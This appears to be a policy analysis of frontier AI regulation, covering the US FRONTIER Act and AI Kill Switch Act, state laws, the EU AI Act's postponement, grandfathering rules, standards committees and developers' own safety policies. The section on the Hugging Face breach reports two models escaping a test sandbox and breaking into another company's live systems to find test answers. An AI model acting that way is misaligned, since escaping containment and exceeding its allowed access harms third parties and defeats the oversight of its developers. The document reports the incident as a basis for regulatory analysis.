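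On paper, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger than the state laws in several respects. It repeats much of the Illinois audit and, for the very largest developers, adds reviewers licensed by the Commerce Department. These reviewers must report at least every six months on whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate. That would close the loophole that lets an auditor truthfully certify compliance with a poor plan. The bill also borrows New York's registration rule but raises the fine from $1,000 to $10,000 a day.

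The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would bar the rest of the federal government, including the president, from suspending a model on that ground by any other route. Events in June help explain the restriction. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone for almost three weeks. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the government was relying on legally doubtful powers and giving the affected company no fair hearing. The clause would give the government clear authority to suspend dangerous models and protect companies from the improvised use of other powers.

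### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Preemption in the FRONTIER Act became narrower but permanent. The June draft would have preempted all state laws specifically about developing models, but only for three years. The July bill preempts, with no expiry date, state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports where they concern catastrophic risk. Those three subjects are what the state frontier laws mainly cover.

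States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but the wording leaves unclear whether existing state laws count as new. A lawyer for California could argue that SB 53 is an old obligation and survives, while a lawyer for a developer could argue that any duty beyond federal law is new. If the developer won, California could not enforce its framework rule during the months before a federal one took effect. The ban on enforcing state law has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports.

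A one-line amendment could fix the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applies. The objection to a permanent ceiling is harder to answer. If a new kind of danger in 2029 called for a different sort of disclosure, no state could require that disclosure. Congress would have to act again, and its record so far doesn't suggest it would do so quickly.

In November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The federal standard would become a minimum instead of a maximum. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would presumably give way to the federal 72 hours, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. The rewrite would also add disclosure and audit duties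 for AI systems that help build their successors.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which take away what his side gained in the June compromise. That compromise held together because one side got a federal ceiling, which spares companies from following fifty sets of state rules, and the other got provisions to reduce catastrophic risk. Replacing the ceiling with a floor gives up most of the benefit of uniformity, because states can add stricter rules. For people whose goal is to reduce catastrophic risk, the ceiling was useful only for winning the votes of those who want uniformity.

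### What puts a developer above the line

Every one of these measures needs a coverage threshold, the amount of computing, spending, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. Two other proposals show how widely thresholds can differ. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the coverage rule in the policy framework behind it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

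| Law or proposal | Technical test | Money test | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws (heavier duties) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million revenue a year | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | Introduced |
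| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year | Introduced |
| Anthropic's framework | Trains very large models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Company proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bills | More than 10²⁵ operations | None reported | Introduced |

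Legislators like thresholds based on training computation because a developer knows the figure before training starts and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a certain hacking ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, below the threshold. A developer might also stop a training run just short of the threshold and call any further training fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act blocks that by counting later training towards the total.

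The bill does much less about improvements in methods. The official in charge may raise the computing and money thresholds but cannot lower them. The bill tells that official to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which would usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. Every two years the official must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. If a model below the thresholds has become dangerous, the official can only leave them unchanged or raise them, and raising them would make the problem worse.

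A threshold set in dollars of computing also goes out of date, because computing gets cheaper. A model that costs $160 million to train at this year's cloud prices would cost about $82 million in three years if prices fell 20% a year. Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would still cover that model depends on which year's prices the government uses, and the bill leaves that choice to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

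Revenue tests have a different weakness, which is that they miss developers who build something dangerous without selling it. A laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on AI for three years, train a very large model and keep it for internal research. With no revenue, it would escape the heavier state duties. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers, which apply only to those that meet the spending test and have more than $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's version would cover it because meeting either test is enough. The sponsors said they added a spending test to leave smaller innovators alone, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Covering developers that meet either test would hardly endanger that goal, since a small innovator doesn't spend a billion dollars.

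A developer could put its models in one company and its sales in another, so the bills add up the revenue of affiliates. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a company with a lot at stake might litigate the point.

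The most direct test would be capability, meaning what the model can do. In the FRONTIER Act as introduced, computing and money decide who has to comply, although Saxena described the Act as setting obligations by capability. Capability matters only afterwards, when the developer assesses its own model or the Secretary considers an emergency order. One practical reason is that a capability test requires someone to examine the finished model, and the developer has both the best access to it and the strongest reason to find that it falls below the threshold.

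How far a company will go to stay below a threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. A frontier developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, so the $500 million threshold in the state laws probably distorts behavior very little. But crossing the 10²⁵-operation threshold in the Sanders–Casar bills during the pause could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes, which would give developers a strong reason to find out how much they could do with slightly less computation.

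### The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They then compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while searching for answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

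Days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented as a response to the threats the breach had revealed. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917) would require developers to report incidents within 15 days and to be able to shut down their models. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. When these rules would apply depends on the bill's definitions, and the breach is a good test of them.

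Both models were among OpenAI's most advanced, so each probably used more than $100 million worth of computing, although the government would need OpenAI's figures to be sure.

The revenue test is less clear. The developer must offer "such technology" to outsiders and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI easily meets this test if the phrase refers to all its large models together. But the bill defines the technology as "an artificial intelligence system", in the singular. If each model counts separately, the unreleased model meets neither condition, since it had no customers and no revenue. A released model would also be exempt at first. One that went on sale in March 2026 and earned $2 billion by December would come under the Act only in January 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025.

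The bill's covered incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). A model that escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company otherwise seems to fit the definition, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

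A decent counterargument is that the test ended once the models reached Hugging Face's live systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and those systems were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the evaluation was still running. The Secretary would have to win that dispute before a court would uphold the order, even though the power exists for emergencies.

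The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would test less if they had to report every success as an incident. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would serve that purpose just as well, but the department could not make this change by itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of the covered companies and technology every year, but not the definition of an incident.

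The bill is about runaway models, but its definition leaves out the best-known case of one. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the sponsors apparently wrote the definition before they knew about it. The exclusion was still there when they introduced the bill, ten days after the date on that text.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would have handled the breach better. Its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for tests. The bill exempts evaluations only when the incident is a model deceiving its developer, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit such behavior". It also covers models used only inside a company. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

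### Bills introduced and laws passed

The breach prompted activity in Congress. More than two dozen House members have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate accidents and help write bills. Moran chairs it with two Democrats. Lau and colleagues also report that some Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

The elections of 3 November then gave Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the figure does not separate concern about AI from concern about data centres. By Landes's account, communities around the country also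 voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The main worries there were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so those votes do not show what people think about audits of frontier models.

Better evidence of public support comes from an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, from early 2026, before the breach, in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The summer's incidents may therefore have changed people's attention to the issue more than their opinions.

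None of this had become federal law by early December. The three binding state laws had passed their legislatures before the breach became public, and the federal accord that followed was voluntary. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

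Starting again could produce a stronger bill. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's compromise. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes well beyond any of the state laws. It includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* presented the outline alongside the objection from Casar, who wants a ban.

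But the new Democratic majority can't pass most bills alone. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and the signature of a president who has called for a single, minimally burdensome federal standard, so Republicans who want preemption can still ask for it. Bills face fewer obstacles in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more of them in November, and Michigan and Massachusetts already had frontier bills pending. If those states copy the existing laws, their choice between California's text and Illinois's will determine whether their developers face an audit.

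## Why start dates move

Even when a duty survives the drafting of a bill, legislators can later postpone its start date without changing the duty itself. Postponement is easier to defend than repeal because legislators don't have to argue against the rule. They can say they support it and only want it to start properly. The largest example of such a delay in AI regulation so far is the European Union's AI Act.

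### How August 2026 became December 2027

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. As William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) shows, the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or deciding on loans, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already had their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

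Companies began asking for more time well before the first of those dates. In June 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed for compliance were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). On 3 July, European chief executives published a letter asking for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025). There were 46 of them, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later.

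The European Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in the *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He argued that the dates were set in a law that Parliament and the member states had adopted, and that the Commission's job was to enforce it. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that several EU countries, as well as the companies, had been pressing for a pause.

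The rest of the briefing was less firm. Regnier mentioned that a "simplification omnibus" was coming later in the year. A journalist pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had just told Politico that the technical standards would be ready in a month and that she would decide on a pause then. The journalist understood that the standards were a year away. Regnier answered that they would be ready when they were ready, and that the Commission wasn't writing them. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* gave Virkkunen's deadline for the decision as the end of August.

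Regnier was right that the Commission could not move a legal deadline by itself, but it could propose a law that would. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments that included a delay. Parliament and the governments agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

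The listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, twelve months later.

The postponement did not change the dates for the duties of general-purpose model providers, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. A frontier developer therefore got no extra time to document its models or reduce their serious risks. It would get extra time only for a separate high-risk product, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

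### Late standards and missing authorities

Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies and approve the bodies that certify products.

The standards really were late. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up their work on the Act. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip its final vote. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target, at least two months after the high-risk rules were supposed to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the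 first finished standard, on quality management, in July 2026. The Commission officially recognized it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules for ten weeks before they could rely on even this first standard.

The member states were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both required kinds of authority. Another twelve had partly done so, and six had named none.

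A government can reasonably say that it doesn't control how fast a standards committee works, but it does control whether it appoints a regulator. The governments in the Council voted for a postponement that they justified partly by their own failure to make appointments. By the test given earlier, this counts as stalling, even if the difficulty had become real. There is no sign that any country held back deliberately, but a government that wanted more time could have helped justify a postponement simply by not appointing a regulator.

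The Commission could also have examined the delay more carefully. It published no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. But there was at least one real option to compare, since Parliament and the Council later replaced the Commission's method of setting the dates. The Commission did estimate that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but nobody published a matching estimate of how sixteen more months without the high-risk rules might harm job applicants or borrowers.

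Comparing duties within the same law, as suggested earlier, helps show whether lobbying or missing standards caused the delay. The executives asked for relief from both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules, but got it only for the high-risk rules, which depended on missing standards and on 27 sets of national authorities. The general-purpose rules, which rely on a voluntary code and a single supervisor in Brussels, went ahead. This favours the official explanation that missing standards caused the delay. It isn't conclusive, because the general-purpose duties began four weeks after the letter, too soon for any legislature to change them. However, the Omnibus could have suspended them later and didn't.

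The companies objected partly to the content of the rules, which the delay did little to change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will raise the same objections again in 2027.

### Fixed dates and dates tied to readiness

Under the Commission's original plan, the rules for listed uses would start six months after the Commission decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines existed, and those for regulated products would start twelve months after that decision. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

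Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and made its two latest possible start dates the fixed dates, a change that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as one of the main compromises. The Commission's version could therefore have started the rules earlier than the law now does, but never later. If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 March 2027, the rules for listed uses would have started on 1 September, three months sooner than under the fixed date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date.

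Under a readiness condition, nobody has to comply with a requirement before there is a way to show compliance. But the condition also lets anyone who can slow the preparations delay the law. Companies can do this through the staff they send to the committees that write the standards, and governments can do it by appointing regulators late. The Commission itself would have come under pressure to withhold its decision, which it could have done without a vote and with little news coverage. Meanwhile, companies that wanted to comply would have had to guess when to start spending, with perhaps six months' warning.

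Fixed dates remove that guesswork but don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, regulators will have to enforce rules that companies can't easily show they have met, or legislators will have to amend the law again. Parliament and the Council wrote in the preamble that the Commission "should ensure" that the supporting measures are in place in due time, but the Commission faces no consequences if it fails.

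Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension, since the new dates don't depend on the publication of standards. This is sensible legal advice but a weaker prediction, because the August 2026 date didn't depend on standards either and it was still postponed. A company that prepared on time for August 2026 spent money earlier than it needed to, while a competitor that waited lost nothing. Both will remember this when they plan for December 2027, which is the time-inconsistency problem described earlier.

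On balance, the Commission's version was slightly better as written, because it had the same latest start dates and some chance of an earlier start. But an earlier start depended on the Commission being willing to declare the tools ready, and both versions depend on legislators keeping to the final date when it arrives.

### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered uses such as hiring and lending and did not regulate frontier models as such. It required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he publicly asked the legislature to improve it before that date, so companies knew from the start that the text might change.

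The legislature returned to the law in a special session in August 2025. Members couldn't agree on a replacement and instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026. In 2026, before the original duties had applied, they passed a narrower law to replace it. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

The postponement in August 2025 left every duty in place but gave the law's critics another regular legislative session in which to change those duties. By then, no company was running a compliance programme that it would have wanted to protect. Supporters of the rewrite can fairly say that the first version was vague and expensive for small firms. But that version produced no complaints, enforcement cases or compliance records, so nobody will find out how it would have worked.

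The EU's delay could be used in the same way. The Commission has begun a wider "digital fitness check" of its technology laws, and the high-risk rules won't apply during that review.

### Four delayed regimes outside AI

Other industries offer longer records, with enough time elapsed to see how some of the delays ended.

| Regime | First date | Final date | Reason given for the delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
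| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404(b): auditors must report on small listed companies' financial controls | Financial years ending from 15 April 2005 | None | Cost to small companies, and time to study it | Congress exempted these companies permanently in July 2010 |
| Positive train control: automatic braking on US railways | 31 December 2015 | 31 December 2020 | Cost, technical difficulty, and trouble getting radio equipment and spectrum | Railways finished in December 2020 |
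| EU Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2020; 26 May 2024 for devices with certificates under the old rules | 26 May 2021; end of 2027 or of 2028 for the older devices, depending on risk | The pandemic, then too little capacity at the bodies that certify devices | New devices follow the new rules; many older ones can stay on sale under old certificates |
| CMMC: cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors | From 30 November 2020, reaching all relevant contracts by 1 October 2025 | From 10 November 2025, reaching all relevant contracts by 10 November 2028 | Cost and complexity, especially for small contractors | Five levels became three, and many contractors may assess themselves |

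The table includes these four regimes because their start dates moved, so we can't use them to estimate how often dates move. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every staged safety rule that a set of legislatures passed in some period, including the many that began on schedule, and count the delays. Famous delays are also better documented than punctual starts. The four cases can still show how a delay proceeds once it has begun.

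The Sarbanes-Oxley delay happened in small steps. Congress passed the law in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, then repeatedly postponed the auditor's report for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, usually by about a year. In October 2009 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, announced an extension to June 2010 and said it would be the last. Congress then removed the requirement for these companies altogether. By then they had gone about five years past the first deadline without the report, and the memory of Enron had faded.

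The railways' delay ended better. Congress ordered automatic braking in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. By 2015 most railways were far from ready, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals on 1 January 2016 rather than break the law. Two months before the deadline, Congress gave them three more years, plus up to another two for any railway that had installed the equipment, acquired its radio spectrum, trained its staff and met other conditions. The last railways finished in December 2020.

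The delay past the 2015 deadline probably led to deaths, though. In December 2017, a passenger train took a bend far too fast near DuPont, Washington, and derailed, killing three people. Automatic braking wasn't yet in operation on that stretch, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, concluded that it would have prevented the crash.

Extensions may work when companies have to earn them, but the cases differ in too many ways to be sure. The railways had to meet milestones and they finished, while the small listed companies had to do nothing and ended up exempt. The EU also set conditions in 2023, when it gave medical device manufacturers more time only if they applied for certification by May 2024 and signed a contract with a certification body by that September. But railway accidents kept reminding Congress why it had passed the law, whereas few people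 notice a weak audit at a small company. It is also easier to check whether a train has the braking equipment than whether an AI developer has taken "reasonable care".

CMMC is closer to Colorado's law. The US defence department had planned to make outside assessors certify its contractors' security, but it began reviewing the scheme in March 2021. That November it suspended the original pilots and announced a simpler version, which lets many contractors assess themselves. A narrower scheme may well have been right for small contractors. That argument also applies to the EU's high-risk AI rules, which can reach firms of any size, but hardly to the frontier laws, whose heavier duties fall on a handful of very large companies.

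### Exempting what is already on sale

When a new rule starts, legislators usually have to decide how to treat products already on sale. Exempting them is called grandfathering. It spares companies the cost of redoing old work, but also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the start date falls under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. The Omnibus clarified that this applies to the "type and model" as a whole. If a company has lawfully sold a single copy before the deadline, it can go on selling identical copies without further certification. So a company that first sells its interview-scoring software in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2035 without ever having gone through a conformity assessment. A competitor that launches the same kind of product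 a month later has to comply in full. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

A system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but after the postponement it may never have to unless its design changes. The European Parliament and Council nevertheless wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks.

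The incentive to launch early can be large. In an invented example, compliance would cost a vendor €300,000, while launching two months early would cost €50,000 in overtime and bug fixes. Rushing would save the vendor €250,000, but the product would probably be less well tested. The exemption also discourages later improvements, because a change that makes the software fairer brings the whole product under the Act if it requires a significant redesign.

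American hauliers faced a similar choice before 2007, when stricter federal limits on soot and nitrogen oxides took effect for new heavy diesel engines. The new engines cost more and buyers worried about their reliability, while a truck with an older engine could stay on the road for decades. Dealers sold about 280,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2006 and about 150,000 in 2007. If sales would otherwise have been equal in the two years, hauliers brought forward about 65,000 purchases. The real number is probably lower, because a weaker freight market would have reduced sales in 2007 anyway.

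An AI vendor can beat a start date more easily than a haulier could. Hauliers had to buy each truck in time to escape the 2007 limits, whereas one early sale can exempt every future copy of a software product. But a significant change ends the exemption, and software companies change their products constantly, while hauliers could leave their engines as they were. How much the exemption matters will therefore depend on what counts as significant. If regulators set the bar low, most exempt products will come under the Act within a year or two, but if they set it high, vendors will describe every update as minor. The Commission listed guidelines on modifications among the guidance it was preparing in November 2025.

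Legislators can also write an exemption that expires. The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025. Releasing a model early to qualify gains a developer two years at most, though that is most of a frontier model's commercial life. The Commission proposed giving existing systems six extra months to meet the rule that AI-generated images and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Parliament and the Council cut this to four months, which gives developers little reason to rush a launch.

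### Signs that a date will slip

The clearest warning that a start date will move is a necessary document due after the legal deadline. In October 2025, anyone who compared the standards bodies' target date with the AI Act's deadline could see that the standards would be late, and the Commission proposed the delay a month later. Comparing the dates takes a few minutes and requires no political forecast.

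Missed preparatory deadlines also suggest that a start date may move. A country that hasn't named a regulator by the legal deadline is unlikely to have a working office a year later, since it still has to find a budget and hire and train staff. EU member states missed this deadline a year before the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

Official denials are much less informative. Regnier and Schapiro both accurately described what their own institutions intended or were able to do, but in both cases a legislature then changed the law. A more useful question is whether a denial covers new legislation. Regnier's denial didn't, and he mentioned the forthcoming omnibus in the same answer.

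It also helps to look at how many companies have prepared, because an extension is more likely when fewer have. The railways could warn in 2015 that they would stop their trains only because the industry was unprepared.

The December 2027 date shows some of these signs. By 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, although the consultation on them had closed in July. A company that can't tell whether the rules cover its product has a good reason to delay spending on compliance. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how makers should monitor their systems after sale, which could leave makers only three months to act on it. But a year remains, one standard has official recognition, and the standards bodies planned to have the others available by the end of 2026.

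Another postponement would need another law. The last one took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, so at the same speed, a second would have to be proposed by late March 2027 to take effect in time. Legislators can move faster in an emergency, as they did in spring 2020, when the EU postponed its medical device rules within weeks. Without such an emergency, a proposal in the first months of 2027 would be a strong sign that the date was about to move again, even if the Commission's spokesman said otherwise.

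## Who decides what compliance means

Legislators usually let others decide what counts as managing a risk. The EU left this to a standards committee for its high-risk rules, and the committee's delays helped postpone them. For general-purpose models, outside experts wrote a code of practice in consultation with the companies that would have to follow it. California lets each developer write its own framework. In each case, the people who draft the details can weaken a duty without changing the law.

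### The European standards committee

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the AI Act standards at the European Commission's request. The national bodies nominate experts, who write a draft in working groups. The draft then goes to a public consultation called the Enquiry, and normally to a final vote of the national bodies. The Commission checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. The standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after it passes that check and appears in the EU's Official Journal.

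Committee work takes years and the experts' employers usually pay for it, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the members came from companies or consultancies. That doesn't show that they weakened the standards, and a standard written without people who build the systems might be impossible to follow. But outsiders have found it hard to check what the committees were doing. A specialist who built a public tracker of the drafts explained on the AI Standards Hub that getting a clear picture had previously required access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes. A European Ombudsman document records that a complainant's representatives met the Commission in January 2025 to ask about the transparency rules and the mix of experts.

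Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the standards organisations' limited resources. Parts of the Act also had no existing international work to build on, and the committee, one of the largest and most diverse in the recent history of European standards, had to reach consensus. All of this could cause delay even if everyone acted in good faith, but a consensus rule also means a determined objector can hold up the work for months.

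The emergency measures that let a draft skip its final vote saved time partly by postponing corrections. When a draft skips the vote, CEN-CENELEC will deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a hospital pointed out that a draft didn't tell makers to test their software on patients like the hospital's, makers could still rely on the flawed version until a revision appeared. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The Commission could still catch a bad gap when it checked the standard, but it was also under pressure to have something ready.

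### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments signed up to comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, over two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

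The first draft listed six kinds of risk that every developer of the most powerful models must assess, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final version requires signatories to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more say over whether those risks matter. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested when the third draft moved in this direction.

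A shorter list concentrates effort on the largest disasters. Other EU law covers discrimination, but some of it, the high-risk rules for hiring and lending, has been postponed.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

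Because developers could refuse to sign the Code, they had bargaining power they wouldn't have had with a statute. The chairs heard from about a thousand participants, but the Code would have meant little unless a handful of companies signed it. Even so, the chairs kept duties that developers had reason to dislike, such as giving the AI Office a report on each of the most powerful models.

The Code also leaves much of the definition of compliance to the developer. A signatory must define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities, but the signatory itself proposes where those levels lie and how much risk is acceptable.

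OpenAI has proposed a similar partnership for the United States, in which a federal centre would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warned that a body which updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. For binding rules, she pointed to the usual American safeguards of public notice, a chance to comment and a stated reason for every change.

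### Frameworks that developers write themselves

SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. According to a report by Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a developer's framework must be. Few people have the expertise to answer that, and they move between developers and regulators. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

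California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so voluntary policies are a better record of what happens to rules that companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted something similar. Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53 is a separate document, so breaking or rewriting the policy doesn't by itself break California law. But Anthropic writes both documents, and under similar commercial pressure.

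Anthropic wrote in the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted that passage when Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under that version, if Anthropic couldn't protect a model properly, even with stopgaps, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

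Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, split the company's old promises into two lists. One contains what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone, including security against state-backed thieves.

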